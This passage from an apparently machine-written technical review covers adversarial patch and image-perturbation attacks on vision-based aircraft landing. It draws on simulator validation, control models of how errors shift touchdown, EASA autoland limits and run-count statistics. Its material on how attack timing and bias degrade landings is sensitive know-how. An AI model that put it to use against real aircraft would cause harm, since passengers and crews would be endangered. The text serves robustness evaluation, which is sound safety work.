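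The lighting on a pasted patch must also match the scene. *REAP* (2022), a benchmark for patches on road signs, gives examples of pasted patches that are too bright for their surroundings or do not tilt with the sign. *REAP* adjusts both perspective and lighting, and checks the method against 44 pairs of photographs of real signs, with and without a patch, by comparing the position of the patch's corners and the brightness of its pixels. A landing study could make the same check with photographs taken from an aircraft.

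A set of stored images also cannot show the same pattern from every position that a disturbed aircraft might reach. *AdvScene* (2026) criticizes patch tests on fixed images for limiting how far researchers can vary the viewpoint or camera path within a scene. It instead reconstructs real scenes from photographs and places the patch inside them. This suits a closed-loop test, where the attack changes the camera's path.

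If the attacker has access to the image data, changing finished images is the correct method, but the change must go into each image as the simulation produces it. Changes prepared in advance for each image of a normal approach no longer fit once the aircraft leaves the normal path. Recomputing them during the flight requires a much more capable attacker, so a study should state whether its attacker can do this.

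### The same landings in the air and in simulation

Few studies have flown the same landings in reality and in simulation. Miao, Shen and colleagues (2025) did so in *FalconWing*, using a 150-gram model aeroplane in a 40 m by 20 m indoor arena. They built the simulated arena by Gaussian splatting from about 2,000 photographs. To model the aircraft, they recorded a pilot's commands and the aircraft's movements, then fitted simple equations to predict the movements from the commands. The vision controller, a neural network trained entirely in simulation, turned images and recent commands directly into new commands.

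The team flew ten real landings, estimated the aircraft's state at the moment the controller took over, and replayed each landing in simulation from that state. They also flew the simulated landings with a second controller that received the aircraft's true position, which they could not do in the real flights because the arena had no system for measuring it.

| | Landed on the runway | Mean distance from centreline | Mean for the eight runs that succeeded in reality |
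|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, true position | 10 of 10 | 15 cm | 17 cm |
| Simulation, vision | 10 of 10 | 37 cm | 39 cm |
| Real flight, vision | 8 of 10 | 51 cm | 51 cm |

Miao and colleagues give the mean distance from the centreline in the real landings as 41 cm, but this is the sum for the eight successful landings divided by ten, which counts each failure as a landing exactly on the centreline. The correct mean is 51 cm, so the simulation underestimated the distance for those eight runs by about a quarter.

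Individual landings agreed less well than the averages. In four of the eight runs, the real and simulated distances were within 8 cm of each other, but in two the real aircraft landed more than 40 cm farther out than its replay. Some of this disagreement may come from errors in the starting states, which the team had to estimate from the camera images. That method's average error was 42 cm in position (14 cm sideways) and 2.4 degrees in heading.

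The two failures matter more than the averages. Both followed a handover with the nose pointing steeply down, and the video flickered both times. The simulated aircraft, however, landed successfully from the same estimated states. A simulator that draws only clean images cannot reproduce the flicker, and Miao and colleagues also list effects missing from their aircraft model, such as sideslip and propeller airflow. An attack study is meant to find rare failures like these, so good agreement on ordinary landings would not be enough to validate its simulator.

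The experiment was also easy to simulate. There was no wind, the approaches were straight and about 20 to 30 m long, and the photographs came from the same camera that flew the landings. An airliner's approach lasts far longer and passes through changing light and air. But the model aeroplane had only a cheap analogue camera and no help from other sensors, and an airliner would have better equipment. The 12 cm gap therefore cannot simply be scaled up to a full-size runway.

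### Digital attacks and printed ones

*FalconWing* did not test attacks, and a simulator that predicts normal landings well may still predict the effects of an attack poorly. The best evidence of this in these sources comes from Du and colleagues' tests on cars. They pasted patches into images, then printed the patches and filmed them with real cars from above. Some patches were on the car's roof and others were on the ground around it. The table gives the average fall in the network's confidence. The results for printed patches are from parked cars in sunlight.

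| Patch and site | Pasted into images | Printed, grey car | Printed, white car |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof, side street | 71% | 75% | 72% |
| Around the car, side street | 81% | 57% | 25% |
| On the roof, car park | 88% | 49% | 25% |

At the side street, the patch around the car did best in the digital test, but the roof patch worked better once printed. The roof patch also did better at the car park than at the side street in the digital test, but worse there once printed. The percentages are not exactly comparable, because the digital test used the same images with and without the patch, while the physical test compared separate films, and there were only a few cars. Still, the white car's results range from 72% to 25%, which is too wide a spread for the scoring alone to explain.

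Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, repeated the digital part and again found that the patch around the car lowered confidence more than the patch on the roof, by 86% against 73%. They took their physical results from Du and colleagues. They suggest that a patch on the ground, which doesn't move with the car as a roof patch does, works only if it is in the right place relative to the car, and that this placement can be exact in software but not in a real scene.

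In their results, the choice of score also affects which patch appears stronger. Without a patch, the network's mean average precision was 56%. The roof patch reduced it to 6.0% and the patch around the car to 7.5%, so by this measure the roof patch was already slightly stronger in the digital test. Part of the apparent reversal between digital and printed attacks may therefore come from scoring confidence instead of detection.

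Both studies also added simulated rain, fog and snow while designing the patches, to prepare them for bad weather. This made the patches less effective, as measured by the confidence score, even when the test images also had simulated weather. More variety in a simulation does not necessarily make its results more realistic. For a landing study, the safest reading is that a simulated attack shows what could happen if the pattern looked the same to the real camera as it does in the simulator, and that testing this condition requires photographs of a real pattern.

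### How regulators check a landing simulator

Aviation regulators already rely on simulated landings, but only alongside real ones. Under the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) requirements for automatic landing systems, *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022), a manufacturer may use simulation to show that landings stay within the permitted limits across many combinations of wind, weight and other conditions. Flight tests must then validate the simulation, and EASA notes that these test programmes have typically used 100 landings.

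The flights have to cover difficult conditions and should reach the full steady wind used in the simulation. If the weather does not allow this, EASA may accept at least four landings at 80% or more of that wind, with simulation covering the rest, provided that the simulation matches those landings well and the system still has control to spare.

Thin air at high airports changes how an aircraft lands. A manufacturer can use simulation to extend its test results to higher airports than those it has flown to, but the permitted gap shrinks as elevation increases. Test landings at 5,000 feet can support approval up to 8,000 feet, while landings at 9,000 feet can support approval only up to 10,000 feet. Simulation does not count towards approval from 11,000 feet upwards.

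EASA also asks manufacturers to examine awkward terrain if the system depends on height above the ground. One example is a 6 m high sea wall 60 m before the threshold, which would make a radio altimeter's reading drop suddenly just before the flare.

These rules were written for radio guidance. They include standard models of wind and radio signal errors, but no standard model of a camera image. The closest provision covers fog in simulator tests of head-up displays, which show the pilot guidance on a transparent screen. The manufacturer may propose its own fog model for these tests, and EASA decides whether to accept it. An attack is even harder to model because the attacker chooses it and can look for conditions that the test flights did not cover.

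Engineers could validate the simulator by checking its parts separately, since nobody would fly 100 attacked landings in an airliner to do it. Ordinary test landings can validate the aircraft model and the clean images. An aircraft can photograph a real attack pattern on the ground while its pilots fly without using the network, and engineers can compare the network's errors on those photographs with its errors in the simulator. They can also add an artificial position error to the autopilot's input at a safe height and see whether the aircraft moves as predicted. EASA already recommends that certification flights include individual landings with the approach speed deliberately 5 knots too low or 10 knots too high. Separate checks would still leave the last few seconds uncertain, because test pilots cannot safely complete a landing with a false position close to the ground.

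## Why can the same image errors lead to different landings?

A position error spoils a landing only if it lasts long enough to move the aircraft off course and leaves too little time to return. The same 200 bad images can therefore leave an airliner almost on the centreline or nearly 10 m from it, depending on the direction and timing of the errors.

### A teaching model of sideways control

Let $y$ be the aircraft's true distance to the right of the centreline and $b$ the error in its estimated position. The autopilot sees an offset of $y + b$ and steers back at a speed proportional to it:

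$$\frac{dy}{dt} = -k\,(y + b)$$

With $k = 0.1$ per second, an aircraft that appears to be 10 m off the centreline moves back at 1 m/s. This is a teaching model, which leaves out the filter, the wind and the time an aircraft takes to bank. If the aircraft starts on the centreline and $b$ is constant, the solution is

$$y(t) = -b\left(1 - e^{-kt}\right)$$

Suppose an attack makes the aircraft appear 15 m too far right for 10 seconds, or 200 images at 20 per second. The aircraft moves 15 × (1 − e⁻¹), or 9.5 m, to the left. Once the images are clean, this offset shrinks by a factor of $e^{-kt}$. If 20 clean seconds follow the attack, 1.3 m remains at touchdown. If the attack instead ends at touchdown, all 9.5 m remains. A 15 m sideways shift gives the same IoU at any distance from the runway, so the two approaches have the same average IoU.

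### Random errors and biases

Now suppose each of the 200 errors is still 15 m, but falls to the left or right at random. The autopilot starts to correct in one direction and soon has to reverse, so most of the errors cancel. For independent errors of typical size $\sigma$ and a time $\Delta t$ between images, the aircraft's typical offset settles at about

$$\sigma_y = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{k\,\Delta t}{2}}$$

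which is 5% of $\sigma$ here. The table compares four patterns of error in the teaching model.

| Error in each of the 200 images | Offset when the attack ends | Offset after 20 clean seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m, alternating left and right | under 0.1 m | under 0.1 m |
| 15 m, left or right at random | typically 0.7 m | typically 0.1 m |
| Typically 15 m, drifting from side to side over a second or so | typically 4 m | typically 0.5 m |
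| 15 m, always to the right | 9.5 m | 1.3 m |

The third pattern is the most realistic for ordinary vision errors. On one real runway approach, Valentin and colleagues found that the correlation between successive camera errors fell below a third of its maximum only when the measurements were a second apart. The 4 m in the table is based on the assumption that the correlation falls to a third of its value each second. Treating 20 images per second as 20 independent measurements would make the landing look much safer than it is.

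U.S. rules for radio guidance separate slow errors from fast ones. eCFR's *§ 171.303 Definitions*, which covers microwave landing systems, defines "path following error" as the part of the guidance error that can move the aircraft off its path. For sideways guidance, this is mainly errors that take more than about 13 seconds to complete a cycle. "Control motion noise" consists of errors with cycles of about 0.6 to 21 seconds, which move the controls and tilt the aircraft. An error that changes sides with every image completes a cycle in 0.1 seconds, too fast to contribute much to either.

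Lanman (1971), in *An Investigation of Microwave Landing Guidance System Signal Requirements for Conventionally Equipped Civilian Aircraft*, simulated a Convair 880 airliner and a Twin Comanche light aircraft. Random signal noise had little effect on touchdown safety, but it made the controls move more than pilots would accept. Even noise with a correlation time of 3 seconds, typical of an ILS, widened the Convair's sideways spread at touchdown by only 11% in the worst wind. A constant bias, by contrast, moved the whole flight path. The signal errors were at most a few metres, so the results do not show that an aircraft can tolerate large random errors.

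A bias can also come from a simple mechanical fault. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (2022) reports that a vision-based controller consistently failed in taxiing tests in the X-Plane flight simulator after the camera was knocked askew.

The filter's settings matter most for short attacks. The Kalman filter in the earlier example, with a gain of 0.2, took up almost 90% of a bias within ten images, but one with a gain of 0.02 takes up only 18%. After 200 images, both have taken up at least 98%. The drawback of a low gain is that the filter relies more on its own predictions. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019), in *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*, proved that such a trade-off is fundamental. An estimator tuned for the greatest accuracy on its training data tends to do badly when the camera's errors differ from those in that data.

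### Lost detections

When the network fails to detect the runway, the filter can carry its estimate forward without a new position from the camera, which engineers call coasting. Suppose the filter's estimate of sideways speed is wrong by 0.5 m/s. Over one missed image, the position error grows by 2.5 cm. Over 200 consecutive misses, it grows to 5 m, and in the teaching model the aircraft ends up 1.8 m off the centreline. If the 200 misses are instead spread over 20 seconds, with a detection after each one, the detection rate for the whole approach is the same, but the filter never coasts long enough for the position error to matter.

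Inertial sensors help the filter keep estimating the aircraft's position without image measurements, but their errors build up. A constant accelerometer error of 0.01 m/s² adds 0.5 m of position error after 10 seconds and 18 m after a minute. Zhu and colleagues' simulator can generate inertial readings with such errors alongside the images, which lets researchers test different sensors on the same landing approach.

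Coasting also preserves any error in the filter's estimate from just before the detections stopped. *Vision-based Target Pose Estimation with Multiple Markers for the Perching of UAVs* (2023) describes a drone whose filter assumes constant velocity. If the drone loses sight of its target during a rapid movement, the filter's estimate keeps moving in a straight line at the last estimated speed. The team therefore made the estimated speed fade towards zero when several images in a row had no detection. An airliner's filter could not do this with forward speed, because the aircraft is still moving at 70 metres per second.

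A filter may also create gaps by rejecting detections. In the simulated landing system of *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System* (2023), a second Kalman filter tracks the runway landmarks in the image. If a landmark jumps too far from its previous position, the filter uses its own prediction instead of the detection. This removes isolated large errors, but a slow drift can pass the check. The system also switches from the runway corners to the aiming-point markings within 20 m of the runway, so corner errors stop mattering then.

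*Vision based navigation system for an aircraft in approach phase* (Kartikeyan and Steck, 2026) tested a Wichita State University filter in X-Plane. The filter combined irregularly timed position estimates from the camera with simulated inertial and radio-altimeter readings. On approaches starting 3 and 10 nautical miles out, the filter smoothed noise, rejected false spikes and bridged gaps in the camera data. Height errors on final approach stayed under about 30 feet (9 m).

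However, a person flew these approaches by hand, so the filter's output did not steer the aircraft and the loop was not closed. The study shows that the filter produces a smoother position estimate, but not that an autopilot using it would land safely, and it did not test attacks. The NASA work by Kawamura, Kannan and colleagues, *Vision-Based Precision Approach and Landing for Advanced Air Mobility*, has a similar gap. They combined camera-based positions with inertial data after the simulated flights, while the flight controller was still under development.

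### Time to recover

The teaching model gives the offset at touchdown for any number of clean seconds after the 10-second attack:

| Clean seconds before touchdown | Offset at touchdown |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 m |
| 5 | 5.8 m |
| 10 | 3.5 m |
| 20 | 1.3 m |
| 30 | 0.5 m |

An airliner reaches a decision height of 200 feet roughly 20 seconds before touchdown. At 70 m/s, it has about 1,400 m left to fly. A light aircraft at half that speed takes 40 seconds to cover the same distance, which is enough time to reduce a 9.5 m offset to 0.2 m if its autopilot responds as quickly as the airliner's. Lanman's simulations support that assumption, at least for the first part of the correction. After a sideways displacement, the Convair first reached the centreline in 10.0 seconds and the Twin Comanche in 10.5.

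### An error that shrinks with distance

A constant shift in the image causes a smaller position error as the aircraft approaches. In the earlier pixel-to-metre example, a 5-pixel shift corresponded to an angle $e$ of 0.0025 radians, which is a position error of 15 m at a distance of 6,000 m but only 2.5 m at 1,000 m. An aircraft with this error all the way down still does not land exactly on the centreline.

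Let $T$ be the time of touchdown and $V$ the aircraft's speed. The distance to the touchdown point is $V(T - t)$, so the position error is $b = eV(T - t)$ and the model becomes

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = -k\left[y + eV(T - t)\right]$$

Try a straight-line solution, $y = A + B(T - t)$. Its rate of change is $-B$. Matching the terms that contain $T - t$ gives $B = -eV$, and matching the constants gives $A = B/k = -eV/k$. The full solution is

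$$y(t) = -eV(T - t) - \frac{eV}{k} + Ce^{-kt}$$

The constant $C$ depends on where the aircraft starts, and its effect fades during a long approach. At touchdown $T - t$ is zero, which leaves an offset of

$$|y(T)| = \frac{eV}{k} = \frac{0.0025 \times 70}{0.1} = 1.75\ \text{m}$$

The offset remains because the aircraft responds about $1/k$, or 10 seconds, late. It travels 700 m in that time, and an angle of 0.0025 radians over 700 m produces an offset of 1.75 m.

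Timing matters much less for this kind of error. If the 5-pixel shift lasts for 10 seconds and ends 20 seconds before touchdown, the final offset is 0.4 m. If it covers the last 10 seconds instead, the offset is 0.5 m. The earlier attack shifts the position estimate more, but the aircraft has time to recover. Any study that describes an attack as "constant" therefore needs to state whether it is constant in pixels or in metres.

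IoU also predicts landing outcomes poorly. The same 5-pixel shift gives an IoU of 0.5 at 6,000 m and 0.895 at 1,000 m, so most of the low scores occur far from the runway, where the aircraft has plenty of time to correct its path.

### Where the first-order model fails

The teaching model brings the aircraft smoothly back to the centreline and never past it. Real aircraft overshoot because they have to bank, turn and then level out. In Lanman's simulations, the Convair overshot by 33% of its initial displacement and took 39 seconds to settle within 10% of that displacement. The Twin Comanche overshot by 44% and took 29 seconds. The teaching model settles equally closely in 23 seconds.

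A second-order model, which includes momentum, comes closer:

$$\frac{d^2y}{dt^2} + 2\zeta\omega\frac{dy}{dt} + \omega^2(y + b) = 0$$

Lanman estimated a natural frequency $\omega$ of 0.15 radians per second and a damping ratio $\zeta$ of 0.45 for the Convair. With these values, the 15 m error again moves the aircraft 9.5 m in 10 seconds. But the aircraft is still moving sideways when the attack ends, and it reaches 11.7 m about four seconds later. After 20 seconds without the attack, it is 0.6 m off on the other side, then drifts to 2.4 m before returning. An attack that ends a few seconds before touchdown can therefore do more harm than one that lasts until touchdown.

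The value of $k$ may also change during the approach. Radio guidance measures an angle from a transmitter, and the same sideways distance makes a larger angle closer to the transmitter, so the autopilot reacts more strongly there. In examples from McLean's textbook *Automatic Flight Control Systems*, the glide-path controller is stable 4,000 m from the transmitter but unstable at 200 m, and the sideways controller becomes unstable within about 200 m. A camera system that steers directly by angles in the image could have the same problem, but first converting the image to a position in metres, as PnP does, avoids it.

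Delay is another omission. *Barrier-Shaped Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Landing on a Heaving Ship Deck* (2026) compared a drone's camera-based estimate of vertical speed with accurate motion tracking. The estimate was about 0.49 seconds late, and correcting for that delay removed 91% of the variance in the error. When the drone cut its motors to land, the camera-based estimate of closing speed averaged 0.53 m/s, while the true speed averaged 0.27 m/s. In ten landings, a safety filter sent the drone back to a hover, and it landed on the second attempt. The delay was fairly harmless because the drone was slowing down. If the closing speed had been rising, the same delay would have made a hard landing look gentle.

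### Height errors

On a straight descent at angle $\gamma$, a height error $\Delta h$ moves the point where the path meets the ground by

$$\Delta x = \frac{\Delta h}{\tan\gamma}$$

On a 3-degree approach, if the estimated height is 1 m too high, the autopilot flies 1 m too low and the path meets the ground 19 m short. On the 9-degree approach that Kawamura and colleagues used for air taxis, the same error moves that point only 6 m.

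In Lanman's full simulation, the flare removed little of this shift. On a 2.5-degree path, a height bias of 1.2 feet should move the Convair's path 27.5 feet along the runway, and the simulated touchdown point moved 25 feet. The radio guidance did not control the flare, and a camera used to control it could add further errors.

With the same first-order response as before, a height estimate that is 5 m too high for the last 10 seconds before the flare would leave the aircraft 3.2 m low and move the touchdown point about 60 m closer to the threshold. A constant height error of 30 feet, the approximate limit in the Wichita State study, would move the touchdown point by about 170 m.

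Errors in distance have a similar effect. If the computer places the aircraft 53 m too close to the runway but has the correct height, it steers toward a glide path height that is 2.8 m too low. If that error lasted all the way down, the aircraft would also touch down 53 m short.

### Feedback through the view

The errors discussed so far have not depended on where the aircraft is. In practice, when the aircraft is off its intended path, its camera views the runway from an unusual position, and the network may be less accurate there. *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* (2022) contrasts the independent random noise of control textbooks with vision errors, which may be "wildly biased" and "state-dependent".

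Suppose the network saw few off-centre images in training and understates the aircraft's distance from the centreline by a fraction $s$. With an attack error of $b_0$, the teaching model becomes

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = -k\left[(1 - s)\,y + b_0\right]$$

If the attack continues, the offset approaches $b_0/(1 - s)$. A 5 m error leads to a 5 m offset when $s$ is 0 and a 10 m offset when $s$ is 0.5. If $s$ reaches 1, the autopilot cannot detect the displacement and the offset grows without limit.

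This effect also slows the recovery. After a 10-second attack with a 5 m error, the offset is 3.2 m when $s$ is 0 and 3.9 m when $s$ is 0.5. Twenty seconds after the attack ends, the offsets are 0.4 m and 1.4 m. A network that overstates the displacement would bring the aircraft back faster.

Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, derived a general limit of this kind. They assume that the vision error is at most $R_0$ on the training data and grows by at most $S$ for each unit of distance from it. If $\Phi$ is the most that the control loop can amplify a vision error into a displacement, and the planned path stays on the training data, then

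$$\text{vision error} \le \frac{R_0}{1 - S\Phi}$$

The limit holds only if $S\Phi$ is less than 1 and the system stays within the region where the assumption about $S$ is valid. A less sensitive controller makes $\Phi$ smaller, but it may follow the intended path less closely.

Dean and colleagues tested this with a simple simulated vehicle and camera images from the CARLA driving simulator. Standard controllers, including one with a Kalman filter, drove the vehicle away from the vision software's training data until vision and control failed together. Controllers designed to respect the limit stayed close to the training data. Both sets used the same vision software, so the difference came from the controllers. The vehicle's motion was much simpler than an aircraft's.

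A good average score cannot rule out such a failure. *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (2020) gives a mathematical example in which vision is accurate almost everywhere, but a large error in a vanishingly small set of positions sends the system out of control. The example is deliberately severe, with a system that is unstable without control and a planned path that leads straight to those positions.

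The view also depends on the light. In the taxiing simulations of *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024), an aircraft with the same starting position left the safe zone in one lighting condition and taxied successfully in another. Aircraft that started too close to the edge of the safe zone, especially those facing the edge, failed in every condition. An earlier study, *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022), searched for images that make the whole system fail, rather than images that cause errors only in the vision software.

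Training on displaced views can help a vehicle recover. In *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019) attacked a simulated car whose training had included randomly displaced starting positions. On a straight road, a successful attack pushed the car off its path, but the car then steered back. The left and right steering largely cancelled out, so the steering angles added up to about the same total as in an unsuccessful attack.

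Changing only the controller can make image errors more common and still improve the outcome. *Perceive With Confidence* (2024) reports a robot navigation test in which the object detector stayed the same but the route planner gave ten times more weight to the remaining journey. The robot then visited positions less like those used to calibrate the detector. The misdetection rate rose from 54% to 64%, but the collision rate fell from 14% to 2%.

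## Which landing outcomes are measured, and what counts as failure?

A simulator tracks the aircraft's true position and speed throughout the approach, so a study can record both whether each landing succeeded and how close it came to a limit.

| Outcome | What the simulator records |
|---|---|
| Touchdown position along the runway | Distance from the threshold to the main wheels when they first touch the ground |
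| Touchdown position across the runway | Distance from the centreline to the outermost main wheel at that moment |
| Sink rate | Vertical speed just before the wheels touch |
| Bank angle | Sideways tilt at touchdown, and whether a wing tip, engine or propeller touches the ground before the wheels |
| Side load | Sideways force on the landing gear |
| Runway excursion | Whether a wheel leaves the side or end of the runway during the ground roll, and at what speed |
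| Departure from the approach corridor | Where the aircraft first leaves the permitted region around the glide path, and how far outside it goes |
| Go-around | The height at which it starts, the lowest height the aircraft then reaches, and the cause |

The measured distance from the runway centreline depends on which part of the aircraft a study tracks. If the outermost wheels are 8 m apart, one of them is 4 m farther from the centreline than the middle of the aircraft. A study that reports only the position of a camera mounted in the middle would understate that wheel's distance from the centreline by 4 m.

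Side load comes from touching down while drifting sideways or with the nose pointing away from the direction of travel. In a crosswind, the aircraft has to straighten up just before touchdown, so a false heading at that moment could overload the landing gear even if the aircraft lands on the centreline.

A simulation that stops at touchdown cannot record runway excursions. If the same aircraft lands with its middle 10 m from the centreline of a 45 m wide runway and drifts outwards at 1 m/s without steering back, its outer wheel crosses the runway edge 8.5 seconds after touchdown.

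### The European limits for automatic landing

EASA's *Certification Specifications and Acceptable Means of Compliance for All-weather Operations (CS-AWO)* (2022) sets limits on how often an automatic landing may go wrong. The table also includes the ground-roll limits published with EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.115 Performance demonstration* (2022).

| Event | Highest "average" probability | Highest "limit" probability |
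|---|---|---|
| Touchdown before a point 60 m beyond the threshold | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Touchdown more than 823 m beyond the threshold | 1 in a million | not applicable |
| Touchdown more than 914 m beyond the threshold | not applicable | 1 in 100,000 |
| Outermost wheel more than 21 m from the centreline of a 45 m runway at touchdown | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Load above the structure's design limit | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |
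| Wing tip, engine or propeller touches the ground before the wheels | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a million |
| Ground roll: midpoint between the main wheels more than 8.2 m from the centreline | under 5 in 100 | none given |
| Ground roll: outermost wheel more than 21 m from the centreline at over 40 knots | under 1 in a million | none given |

For the "average" figures, conditions such as wind, weight and radio signal errors all vary as they would in service. For the "limit" figures, the manufacturer holds one condition at its worst value while the others vary. If that condition is the wind, EASA adjusts the permitted probability to account for how often such wind occurs.

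The 21 m limit leaves the outer wheel 1.5 m from the runway edge. The last row of the table applies to systems that must keep steering after a fault.

Manufacturers can meet the structural limit by checking the sink rate and the side load separately. The sink rate must stay within 10 feet per second (3 m/s) or the aircraft's certified limit, whichever is higher. An airliner on a 3-degree path at 140 knots descends at 3.8 m/s, so without a flare it would exceed 3 m/s even if it landed in the right place.

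EASA also allows the landing system to cause a go-around below 150 m (500 feet) in at most 5% of approaches. Issue 2 of CS-AWO keeps this limit from the older rules for decision heights below 200 feet. An aircraft keeps sinking briefly after a go-around begins, so it may touch the runway if the go-around starts very low. In that case, a study should record the touchdown values too.

To check the go-around rate, a manufacturer can count how often the aircraft strays far enough from its path to set off an alert. On a standard ILS, the maximum alert settings correspond to about 0.36 degrees above or below a 3-degree glide path, and about 17 m to either side at the runway threshold. The alert must come within a second. A camera system has no radio beam to measure against, so a study of one has to define its own corridor in degrees or metres.

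EASA wrote these rules for instrument-guided landing, so they are used here only for comparison. The distances are useful whatever caused the error, since a wheel 21 m from the centreline is close to the runway edge. The probabilities are harder to apply because they assume ordinary variation in weather and equipment, not a deliberate attack. EASA's separate rule for undetected navigation errors is closer to the case of an attack.

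Research studies often use simpler limits. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) counts a taxiing run as a failure if the aircraft gets more than 10 m from the centreline. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses the same limit over a 16-second run. Under that rule, an aircraft that is 9 m out and still drifting away at the end counts as safe. Also reporting the aircraft's final distance from the centreline and direction of travel would reveal the drift.

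A safe landing has to meet every limit at once. In *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, Jiang and Yang (2026) therefore give each simulated landing a single pass or fail, based on its position, speeds, pitch angle and contact with both landing legs. They warn against multiplying the success rates for each limit, because the same disturbance can break several limits. If five limits each hold in 98% of landings, all five hold together in 90% to 98% of landings.

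### Requirements for a whole approach

Touchdown limits don't cover the minutes before landing, but researchers can write requirements for the whole approach in temporal logic, a notation for conditions that change over time. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes its main operators: "always", "eventually" and "until".

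*Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System* applies this notation to a simulated Beechcraft Baron 58, a light twin-engined aircraft. Its rule for forward speed, in knots, is

$$\Phi_{\text{speed}}:\quad 1.3\,V_s - 5 \;\le\; u \;\le\; 1.3\,V_s + 10$$

where $u$ is the forward speed and $V_s$ is the stall speed, below which the wings no longer provide enough lift. For a stall speed of 75 knots, the aircraft must fly at between 92.5 and 107.5 knots. The sideways corridor, in metres, is

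$$\Phi_{\text{corridor}}:\quad |y| \;\le\; (x + 3048)\tan 2^\circ$$

where $x$ is the distance to the threshold and $y$ the distance from the extended centreline. The full requirement also includes rules for sideways speed, vertical speed and height, and all five must hold until the aircraft is 5 m above the ground, where the flare begins. Written with only the two rules above, it is

$$(\Phi_{\text{speed}} \wedge \Phi_{\text{corridor}})\;\mathcal{U}\;(h \le 5)$$

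The symbol $\wedge$ means "and", $\mathcal{U}$ means "until", and $h$ is the height in metres.

This corridor extends 134 m to either side at 800 m from the threshold, and still 106 m at the threshold, so an aircraft could stay within it and miss the runway completely. A study of attacks would need a much narrower corridor.

The formula counts a safe go-around as a failure. In standard temporal logic, "until" requires the final condition to happen eventually, but an aircraft that goes around at 60 m never descends to 5 m. Changing the final condition to "the height is at most 5 m or a go-around has begun" fixes this.

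The team compared its rules with data from an airline flight and a private Cessna flight. Both flights broke the forward-speed rule at some point, which the team attributed to noisy measurements and rough limits. Researchers studying attacks should therefore check their rules on runs without an attack first.

A simulator can also calculate robustness, which measures how close an approach came to breaking its requirement. Robustness is positive if the approach met the requirement and negative if it did not. For two rules that must always hold, it is the smallest margin on either rule at any point in the approach.

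Corso and colleagues warn that differences in scale between variables can distort robustness. Suppose an aircraft gets no closer than 3 knots to its speed limits and 90 m to the edge of its corridor. Robustness is the smaller margin, so it is 3, from the speed. If the corridor is measured in kilometres, the same flight has a robustness of 0.09, from the corridor. Dividing each margin by the deviation its rule permits makes the two comparable.

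### How many runs a claim needs

Even a long series of successful landings leaves some doubt about the failure rate. If each run fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of no failures in $N$ runs is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

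The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Medical researchers use the same "rule of three" when a trial finds no side effects, as *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains.

A study needs about three million runs without a failure to show that failures happen less than once in a million landings. At 90 seconds per approach, that is more than eight years of simulated flying. A hundred simulators running in real time would take a month and, at 20 images per second, would have to draw 5.4 billion images in total. If a single run failed, the study would need about 4.7 million runs.

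Demonstrating a looser limit takes far fewer runs. For the 5% go-around limit, EASA accepts 90% confidence, which requires 46 approaches with no failures, 78 with one or 106 with two.

Jiang and Yang compare 10 successful landings out of 10 with 200 out of 200. The success rate is 100% in both cases, but at 95% confidence the true failure rate could be as high as 26% in the first and no higher than 1.5% in the second. The ten successful simulated landings in *FalconWing* were therefore weak evidence of reliability, even before two of the real flights failed.

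These calculations require independent runs. The 1,800 images in a 90-second approach count as one run because they come from the same flight. Repeating an approach with the same wind, light and random seed adds no new information. Results from independent runs apply only to the conditions the study sampled, so three million landings in clear daylight would not establish the failure rate at dusk.

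### Mean shifts and fat tails

Engineers often reduce the number of runs by fitting a normal distribution to the touchdown points and using it to estimate how often landings would fall outside the limits. *Flight Technical Error Evaluations for GBAS* (2018) describes this as the usual way to model autoland performance. The estimate is reliable only if extreme landings follow the same distribution as ordinary ones.

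EASA describes a hypothetical aeroplane that touches down on average 1,500 feet (457 m) beyond the threshold, with a standard deviation of 220 feet (67 m). The table shows two ways an attack could change its landings.

| Case | Mean touchdown point | Standard deviation | Landings short of the 60 m limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 457 m | 67.1 m | 1.7 in a billion |
| Every landing 100 m shorter | 357 m | 67.1 m | 5 in a million |
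| One landing in 1,000 comes from a distribution three times as wide | 457 m | 67.3 m | 24 in a million |

A constant height error of about 5 m could cause the 100 m shift. A study would easily detect this shift, because the mean touchdown point over 100 landings has a standard error of about 7 m.

The third case is a fat tail, in which extreme landings are more common than a bell curve predicts. It could arise if an attack misled the network only in unusual light. The mean stays the same and the standard deviation grows by less than half a percent, but this case produces almost five times as many short landings as the 100 m shift. A bell curve fitted to these landings would predict only 2 short landings in a billion. In 100 runs, there is a 90% chance that none would come from the wider distribution that produces the tail.

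A study should report both the shift in the mean and the extreme landings, including the share outside each limit and the worst case. Sideways errors can cancel out in the mean. If an attack pushes half the landings 10 m left and half 10 m right, the average sideways shift is zero.

### Searching for failures

Random runs are unlikely to produce a rare failure, so researchers often search for one directly. In falsification, a program looks for conditions that make the system break a stated requirement. It simulates an approach, calculates the robustness, and uses the result to choose the next starting position, wind or sensor error. It repeats this, seeking lower robustness, until the value turns negative or time runs out.

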